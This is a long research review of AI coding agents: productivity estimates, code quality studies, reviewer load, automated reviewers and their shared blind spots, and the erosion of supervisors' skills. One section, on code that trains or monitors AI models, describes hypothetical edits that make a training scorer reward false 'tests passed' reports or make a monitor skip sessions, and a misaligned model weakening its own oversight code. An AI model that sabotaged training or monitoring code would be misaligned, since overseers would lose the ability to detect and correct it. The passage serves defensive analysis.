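When respondents were asked what kind of value their week's tasks had created, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". They could evidently choose other kinds of value too, so this doesn't mean that 59% of the work was useless. Some experiments will also prove useful later. But much of what these engineers did with agents had no measurable benefit yet, and Agarwal and colleagues know of no validated way to measure its eventual value.

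### From code to output

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate how much more research people at Anthropic were producing, given that they were merging eight times as much code. The basic model resembles METR's example with documents and pull requests. In it, output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If people spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with the other half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

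The estimate depends heavily on how much of their time people used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half because that was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked, and says a fuller analysis should vary the figure. The same formula gives twice the output if the share was a third, and four times if it was two-thirds.

How well code can substitute for other work affects total output much less than one might expect. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, people will spend less time coding as AI speeds it up. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need AI to make each hour of coding enormously more productive. That would free many hours for other work, so total output would still rise a lot.

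If code is a good substitute for other work, people will instead spend more of their time coding. A much smaller speedup is then enough to produce eight times the code, but they do less of everything else. The two cases end up with almost the same output:

| How well code substitutes for other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
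| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (the basic model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure. If code output had risen 50-fold, substitution would matter far more.

The basic model also treats all code alike, although AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

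### Wordy code and barely useful code

AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. That estimate comes from only ten people, so the true factor could plausibly be from 1.22 to 2.57, and newer models may behave differently. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves about a 4.4-fold increase, which gives about 2.1 times the output in the basic model. Kwa's version with high- and low-stakes code gives 1.8 to 2.1 times.

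Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates the code figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and later eight times the old level. Newer Claude models don't seem to write much wordier code than those of late 2025, so wordiness probably explains little of the later growth.

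Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single check. Such code probably isn't worthless, because people choose to spend time on it. Kwa reasons that most people write it less than 25 times as fast with AI, so code that would take 25 hours by hand takes them more than an hour. If they would rather spend that time on it than on core work, it must be worth at least as much as the core code they could write by hand in an hour, which is one twenty-fifth of what they could write in 25 hours.

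But that reasoning again assumes that people spend their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that they may produce extra code because working with agents is fun, or because their company encourages it.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush thinks a doubling of a researcher's output is plausible, but that Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remains might have very little value, which would leave closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's basic model, that gives about 1.6 times the output.

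| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code, compared with before AI | Output in the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Rush's discounts for wordy and low-value code | about 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, partly because AI probably helps with more than coding. If AI also made people 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the undiscounted estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated a higher, fourfold gain. Their estimate covers something close to METR's old tasks, so if it were right, the gain in value should be at least fourfold. Either AI helps a great deal with the staff's other work or their estimate is too high.

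AI research also needs computing power, so an increase in researchers' output speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. Using a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that if Anthropic's researchers produced 2.8 times as much, its overall research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

### How much reaches users

Kwa uses a model to infer the value of code from how people spend their time. Demirer and colleagues instead looked at how much of the extra code ended up in software that people could use. The GitHub developers they studied had increased their code output by about as much as Anthropic's engineers. Roughly half a year after adopting agents that work alongside them, the developers were changing 8.4 times as many lines as before. But they were making only about twice as many commits, opening 1.7 times as many pull requests, and publishing 1.2 times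 as many releases, which are packaged versions for users to install.

Wordier code can explain some of the gap between lines and commits, but not why pull requests rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues think human work such as reviewing changes and preparing releases limits the final output. But a release may contain more improvements than it used to, so a 20% increase in releases doesn't mean users got only 20% more value.

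App stores show a similar pattern. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by the number of ratings, didn't rise. Over 2025, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. New apps may need longer to attract users, and the figures leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may be where engineers use agents most productively.

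Demirer and colleagues estimate that code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows it, poorer than in any row of the table above. Kwa thinks this is implausible at Anthropic. Even if code were a slightly better substitute than they estimate, AI would have to make each hour of coding about 114 times as productive, and staff would spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Demirer and colleagues studied successive stages of producing software and fitted their estimate to data on autocomplete. But if code is nearly as poor a substitute at Anthropic as they estimate, sensible engineers would have stopped well short of producing eight times as much of it. Much of the extra code would then be wordy or of little use, and Rush's discounts would be more realistic than Kwa's central estimate.

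### Benefits and costs the calculation leaves out

Counting code misses some benefits of agents, because work other than coding may never appear in a commit. In 89% of the JetBrains evaluations, people had used an agent that week for non-coding work, such as analysing data or planning.

The largest omission from Kwa's model is the time people later spend repairing or changing the code, especially code that nobody has read. The model counts lines when they are merged and doesn't deduct this time. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week fixing recently merged code would need 32 hours if she merged eight times as much, with the same rate of faults per line and the same time per repair. Agents can do much of that repair work, so the real figure should be lower, but even a quarter of it would take a full working day each week.

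It therefore isn't enough for AI code to be as easy to maintain per line as human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests by coding agents and comparable people for 90 days after the merge, and found no higher maintenance burden per line for any of the five agents. But at the same burden per line, eight times as many lines still take eight times as much work to maintain. The pull requests had gone through review, so the result may not apply to code that skipped it.

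Reading all the extra code would also take time, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck at the company. Skipping the reading saves that time but may make the code worth less. Kwa notes that code could become even more bloated when people are too busy to read it. The 1.83 figure comes from a trial in which most developers said they read every line, so it may be too low for teams that no longer do.

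Repairs can even make an engineer look more productive. When the shop's engineer finds in April that subscribers paid a day late, she may ask an agent to restore `month_end`, add a test for the charge date, and write a separate date function for the sales report and a script to correct customers' records. A count of merged lines would include all of this code as new output, although most of it only undoes damage from a change she accepted without reading.

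## Code quality and the load on reviewers

How much work it takes to maintain this extra code depends partly on its quality. Two studies by overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University compare open-source projects before and after they adopted AI coding tools. In both studies, the code became harder to follow and stayed that way, while the gains in speed often faded.

### Projects before and after adoption

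*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied 518 projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. Of these, 401 showed no sign of using an AI code editor, and the other 117 had used one before the agents arrived.

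A project's code can get worse for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so both studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers match projects that adopted the tool with similar ones that didn't, then measure how much more the adopters changed. Suppose the adopters go from 100 warnings to 150, while the similar projects go from 100 to 115. The adopters would presumably have reached 115 anyway, so the tool's effect is about 30% more warnings (150/115). This works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the tool. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate before adoption.

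Both teams measured quality with SonarQube, a program that scans code without running it and flags possible bugs, security problems and code that will be hard to maintain. Some of these warnings are false alarms. SonarQube also scores complexity, or how hard the code is to follow. The score rises when, for example, conditions and loops are nested inside one another.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
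|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | No clear change | +36% | No clear change |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | No clear change |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%, but uncertain |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

After projects adopted Cursor, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then returned to normal, but warnings and complexity stayed high. Projects that had no AI editor before they adopted agents kept adding more lines for at least six months, but their extra complexity grew from 21% in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. In projects that already had an AI editor, commits rose only briefly, with the same lasting rise in complexity.

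Much of the decline in the Cursor projects came from having more code, since larger programs usually have more warnings. In a second analysis that accounted for project size, He, Miller and colleagues found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. They also found that complexity slows later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's boost to speed. They think many developers simply got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

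The results for projects with an earlier AI editor are less certain. Their code was already significantly more complex than the comparison group's two months before their first pull request from an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the difference. The median project in the Cursor study had only three contributors, so many of the projects may never have had much code review.

Both studies cover old models. He, Miller and colleagues don't know which model each project used, but their data ends in August 2025, and the second study's data ends in November 2025. On METR's measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model in early 2025, could manage tasks of about an hour and a half, while today's models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

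The averages also hide large differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) returns to the second study's data and checks which projects kept written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside their code. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them. Both groups sped up. The paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test. Teams that write down their standards are probably careful in other ways too, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

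Complexity inside functions doesn't necessarily spread to a program's overall design. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) used the same method on 151 Java projects and counted design flaws, such as two packages that depend on each other. In the six months after adoption, the code grew by 12.8% but the number of flaws hardly changed. Flaws per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7% because there was more code, not because flaws had been fixed. Design problems may also take longer than six months to build up.

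### Bug fixes, security and reverts

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) has the most recent field data, which runs to May 2026. It tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects over 13 months. Later edits changed or removed agents' and people's lines at similar rates, but bug fixes changed more of the agents' lines (4.0% within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of people's). After adjustment for project and file type, the estimated rate of bug fixing was 51% higher for agents' code, with an interval from 6% to 116%.

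That result depends on which changes count as bug fixes. Xia and Miller mostly used rules based on file types and keywords, with an AI model for unclear cases. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the analysis on other data and found that the answer changed with the classification method. They also found that AI models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller's classifier did agree closely with one author's labels on 100 commits, so the extra bug fixing may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

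Xia and Miller also ran security scanners on each commit. Agents' code produced 14% more security warnings per line than people's code, and severe warnings were 51% more common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* instead found suspicious patterns in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than of people's (4.6%). But it searched for only eight kinds of weakness, in code from before August 2025, and more than half of the agents' pull requests it scanned came from Codex. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, perhaps because its typical pull request was over nine times as long as a person's. Neither study confirmed that attackers could exploit the weaknesses.

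It isn't clear that teams revert, or undo, agents' changes more often than people's. Xia and Miller found no significant difference. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, teams reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's, and the rates for the other three agents were close to the rate for people. The study counted a change as reverted if anyone made a revert in the change's main file within 90 days, so some of those reverts may have undone other changes. Teams may also have given Codex easier tasks.

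Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more pull requests without review, developers changed agents' lines sooner relative to people's lines. Each ten-percentage-point increase in unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more upkeep of agents' lines relative to people's, with an uncertainty interval from almost nothing to 12%. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, which could explain the association. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

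### Anthropic's claim of rough parity

In June 2026, Anthropic gave a more favourable account, saying that Claude's code had been somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025, was now roughly as good, and should be better within the year.

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. On whether the code works, it reports that Claude Code succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by a Claude model. On whether engineers can understand and build on the code, Anthropic relies on the opinions of its staff. It says many of them believe the code is at parity with human-written code, but that "there isn't full consensus". It reports no comparison in which engineers rated code without knowing who wrote it, and no count of later repairs.

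Anthropic's staff work with this code every day, so their opinion carries some weight. But their employer sells Claude, and engineers who read only some of the code can't judge the rest. The claim is compatible with Xia and Miller's results, which average over a year of different agents in open-source projects, where the people directing the agents may have been less skilled than Anthropic's engineers.

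### Eight hours of reading a day

Even if each line is as good as before, engineers need time to read the extra code. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code. If everyone's output rises eightfold, as the volume of code did at Anthropic, she needs eight hours a day to read it all at the same speed. If she can spare only two, she reads a quarter of it, and the rest either ships unread or joins a backlog that grows by 30 hours every five-day week. Hiring more engineers doesn't help if they use agents too, because each one also adds eight hours of reading a day.

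Smaller increases also add to reviewers' load. At the unnamed company whose chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests, developers roughly doubled the number, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the average size grew in proportion to the median, reviewers had about 3.6 times as much code to read.

Review also limits how much a team gains from faster coding. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, writing it eight times as fast cuts the total from five hours to an hour and a half, a speedup of 3.3 times. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the hour of review would limit the speedup to five times. Anthropic, which has had this problem itself, relates it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

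### How much review agents' code gets

Researchers have little data on how long reviewers spend reading code, because most studies measure only how long a pull request stays open before the merge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily, but that figure may include time spent waiting.

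Agents' pull requests are merged quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined the history of 2,860 GitHub projects. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in its sample were merged within six minutes. Nobody can carefully review a large change in that time, although the person who ran the agent may have read the code before the pull request was opened.

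The evidence is mixed on whether agents' pull requests get more discussion than people's. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that half of agents' pull requests got no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the pull requests of four out of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did. Both can be true if many of the agents' pull requests get no comments and a few get long discussions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code.

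Studies also differ on how many changes merge without human review, partly because habits changed quickly. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share for agents fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the earlier period, including ones that were never merged. Of these, 61% had no review and most of the rest had only AI reviewers, so 84% had no recorded human reviewer.

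That 84% seems alarming, but it largely reflects which projects the agents were working in. Where agents and people both contributed, their pull requests were about equally likely to lack a human reviewer:

| Share of pull requests | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded human reviewer, in projects with both (Duma and colleagues) | 70% | 69% |
| Merged without human review, February 2026 (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues) | 12% | 14% |
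| Merged after review by someone other than the author (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues) | 25% | 48% |

The difference is clearest in the last row, which counts the person who ran the agent as the author. In 40% of the agents' pull requests, that person was the only one who took part in the review. If the agent is counted as the author instead, that person becomes an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's. Counting it this way seems fair for catching slips in the code. But the person who asked for the sales report may misunderstand what `month_end` is for in the same way as the agent that edited it, while a colleague from the subscriptions team would not.

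### What automated reviewers catch

Many teams now use an automated reviewer for some of their code review. Shen and colleagues describe a typical setup, with Claude Code as the reviewer. It receives the original request and a copy of the project with the proposed change. It can open other files, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It then passes or fails the change and lists the faults it found. An engineer can set how much effort the model puts in, and more effort costs more.

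The trial used 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude models reviewed every change at three levels of effort.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
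| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong changes. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that about a sixth of agents' Django changes that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If a team received changes with that error rate, and a reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong ones and rejected 9% of the right ones, about 9% of the changes it accepted would be wrong, down from 17%. The Opus reviews are cheap, at about nine cents each, but they don't remove the need for other checks.

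The reviewers may be better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter test may have checked behaviour that the request never asked for. Without those 32, the benefit of extra effort was also no longer clear. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses a similar reviewer, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Anthropic found that its own code review tool would have caught about one in three of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had reviewed every change. Those bugs had already got past the engineers and any checks in place, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the tool would have raised. If it had flagged 50 harmless changes for each real bug, engineers might well have dismissed the real warnings, much as tired people approve dangerous commands.

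False alarms are a known weakness of AI reviewers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the models reported fewer false bugs than the models did alone. AI reviewers that can edit code may also break it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), some replaced correct code with code that failed hidden tests.

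It isn't clear that automated review gets agents' code merged sooner. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that people's pull requests merged slightly faster if GitHub Copilot had reviewed them, but bots' pull requests merged at a rate about a fifth lower if it had. Copilot may have found real problems in the bots' pull requests, or teams may have asked it to review the harder ones.

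### When author and reviewer share blind spots

A second check helps most when it misses different wrong changes from the first. If each check misses 45% of wrong changes, about 20% get past both when the misses are independent, compared with 45% when both checks miss the same ones.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model that writes code and a model from the same family that reviews it are likely to make the same mistakes, because they learned from much the same data and were rewarded for the same things in training. The problem is worse if the reviewer sees only the code. A written specification gives it a separate standard to check the code against. In the shop's case, though, the request mentioned only the sales report, so a reviewer would have to search for other uses of `month_end` to find the fault.

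Models can spot some of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that they had written and that a mathematical check had proved vulnerable. When asked to look for security problems, the models flagged 70 of the programs. Every program was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Still, the models had missed these problems while writing the code, so asking separately evidently helped.

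*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared AI reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had produced and which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer of this material, rather than from using models from different companies. On the code alone, however, Claude did better than the outside models.

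Song's experiment also can't settle whether a reviewer shares the blind spots of an author from the same model family, because the errors were planted. The reviewer might easily find planted errors but miss the mistakes the author makes without noticing. Anthropic's test on past incidents has a similar limit. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the test measures how well Claude finds people's mistakes, which may be easier for it than finding its own.

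Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common. This fits the finding in *Confident and Wrong* that some requests mislead models from several companies. A person probably differs more from any of these models than the models differ from each other, which is a reason to have people read some of the code even if they miss more bugs overall.

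### Reading the riskiest changes first

An engineer who can read only a quarter of the code should choose that quarter carefully. If she picks changes at random, she will see about a quarter of those that would cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example from Meta in which a risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If flagged changes take as long to read as others, she could read them all in 48 minutes, compared with two hours for a random quarter of her eight-hour pile. She would see more than twice as many of the changes that cause incidents, though she would still have to recognise the fault in each.

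The sorting should depend on what a change could damage, which isn't always visible in the changed lines. One line in `month_end` looks trivial, but ordinary programming tools can list every part of the software that calls the function. A rule requiring human review of any change to code that billing relies on would have caught the shop's edit. Teams can also ask whether they could undo the harm and how soon they would notice it. A misplaced button is quick to spot and easy to fix, but a wrong charge may go unnoticed for a month and then require refunds.

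Open-source projects already seem to review some kinds of agent-written changes more often than others. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that, in projects that merge some pull requests without review, 25% of agents' bug fixes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganise existing code and 69% of changes to tests. For people's pull requests, the figures ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers think projects decide what to review based on perceived risk.

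If so, they may be wrong about tests. A change to a test can't break the product directly, but it can hide faults in later changes the test is supposed to check. People also depend more on tests when they read less of the code. Agents use mocks more often than people do, which is another reason to follow Osmani's advice and read changes to tests closely.

Any system that sorts changes by risk will rate some dangerous ones as safe. A team can estimate how many by having people read a small random sample of the changes rated safe. Without that check, the team learns about the errors only when something breaks, and changes with unnoticed faults will appear to have been rated correctly.

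### Code that trains or monitors AI models

At an AI company, some of the riskiest code is the code that trains new models or monitors existing ones. Anthropic is giving Claude a growing share of this development work, while another copy of Claude reviews changes to the codebase.

Suppose an agent edits the program that scores a model's answers during training, and the new version gives full marks to any answer that says the tests passed. The program still runs without crashing, but training now rewards false reports, so the next model makes more of them. Engineers may then use that model to write and review the code for its successor. They may never trace the behaviour back to the edit. If they do, they can correct the code in a minute, but the company may have to repeat weeks of training.

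Bugs in monitoring code can be just as hard to notice. If an edit makes a monitor skip half of the agents' sessions, the monitor raises fewer alarms, and the people reading its reports may conclude that the agents are behaving better.

These examples are accidents, but Anthropic also discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It warns of a possible future in which the rare cases in today's models compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A misaligned model might have a reason to weaken the code that trains or monitors it, and a reviewing model from the same family might share its aims and blind spots. If so, adding more reviewers from that family would give little protection.

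Engineers may not be able to read every line of this code either, but they can test what it does. They can run a monitor on recorded sessions that contain known violations and count how many it reports, or give the scoring program false answers and see whether it marks them down. People need to choose those cases themselves and keep them where the agents can't read or change them.

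## The skills needed to step in, and whether they last

People have to understand what a monitor or a scoring program should do to choose good test cases for it. They need similar knowledge to interrupt a coding agent at the right moment and tell it what to do instead. If they delegate most of the work, they may gradually lose that knowledge or never acquire it.

### What experts do differently

In a June 2026 study, Anthropic tried to measure how much a person's knowledge matters, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the person on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

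The expertise rating covers knowledge of the task at hand, not of coding. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking their first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session with Claude but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the shop's case, the engineer decided that the report should include 31 March, and the fault came from the agent's execution decision to edit `month_end`.

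Experts also got more work from each prompt. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap seems to come from the work experts choose. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

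### Sessions that hit trouble

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had done what they set out to do and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the person's confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear signs of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic called a troubled session abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

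| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

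The troubled sessions matter most when engineers supervise by stepping in only when needed. Experts turned these sessions into verified successes nearly four times as often as novices did, and novices gave up about three times as often as everyone else. But most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level. People with a working knowledge of the task rescued at least part of the work about as often as experts did.

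A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings aren't independent. Someone may look like an expert partly because the session is going well. Asking Claude to verify its work can also raise a person's expertise rating, and the resulting tests can make a success count as verified. Partial success doesn't require such evidence, so the gap between 60% and 80% is probably a better guide than the gap between 4% and 15%.

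The study also can't detect silent failures. The shop's engineer got a correct report and passing tests, so her session would count as a verified success even though it moved the subscription charges. If an expert had noticed the problem and objected, the same session would have fallen into the troubled group. The study may therefore understate the value of expertise, because its measure of success doesn't count finding faults that others miss.

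### The paradox of supervision

In its 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision". People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but they may lose those skills if they leave too much of the coding to it. One engineer worried more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work without it. A security engineer said that one of Claude's proposals was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

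Engineers in the study said that someone who tracks down a hard bug reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the fix, and learns how the system works along the way. If Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer skips that reading and might lose those skills. Some engineers now occasionally do a task by hand, even when they know Claude could do it, to stay in practice.

The idea is much older than coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the argument about people who oversee industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, along with the job of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both of these jobs harder:

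1. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one.
2. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.
3. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace that.
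4. Operators who haven't been in control don't know the current state of the plant, and need time to work it out before they can decide well.
5. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the failures of coding agents are often not obvious.

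Some of this applies less to software, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, while an engineer can usually stop the agent and spend an afternoon studying the code. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. But an engineer can't make good use of that time unless she knows how to find a fault, and she has to act quickly if the agent is deleting live files.

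Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. Most senior engineers who supervise agents today learned to code without them. One at Anthropic said they could judge Claude's output because they had learned software engineering "the hard way". If that is typical, good results from experienced supervisors now are weak evidence of how well their successors will do.

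### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help hinders learning. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could read their code and write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

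The developers who worked without AI averaged 67% on the quiz, and those with AI averaged 50%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes its 52 participants as mostly junior, though 29 had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so years of experience evidently don't protect people from this effect when they have to learn something new.

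Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
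| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI. They chose how to use the assistant, though, so they may have scored well because they were more interested in learning. The groups are also tiny. The table suggests that asking for explanations protects learning, but showing this would take another randomised trial.

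The assistant in this trial was a sidebar chatbot, and Anthropic expects tools such as Claude Code to affect learning more. Shen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works for the company, which has no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem.

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested an actual coding agent, though with an older model, GPT-4.1. Among its 54 computer science students, those who used the agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who wrote it with a chatbot's help. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less, so a manager couldn't have told the two groups apart from their output.

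Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending another prompt. The first group had also scored higher on a test beforehand (71% against 60%), which may explain much of the difference. Even that group understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot. Reading an agent's code probably helps people understand it, but in this study it didn't make up for not having written the code themselves.

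Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether the gap lasts. In their experiment with 55 first-year students, those who used ChatGPT scored 89% on three coding problems, against 69% for those who could only search the web. When questioned about the work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group didn't forget noticeably faster, so they had apparently learned less to begin with. But Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI help made no significant difference to what they remembered a week later.

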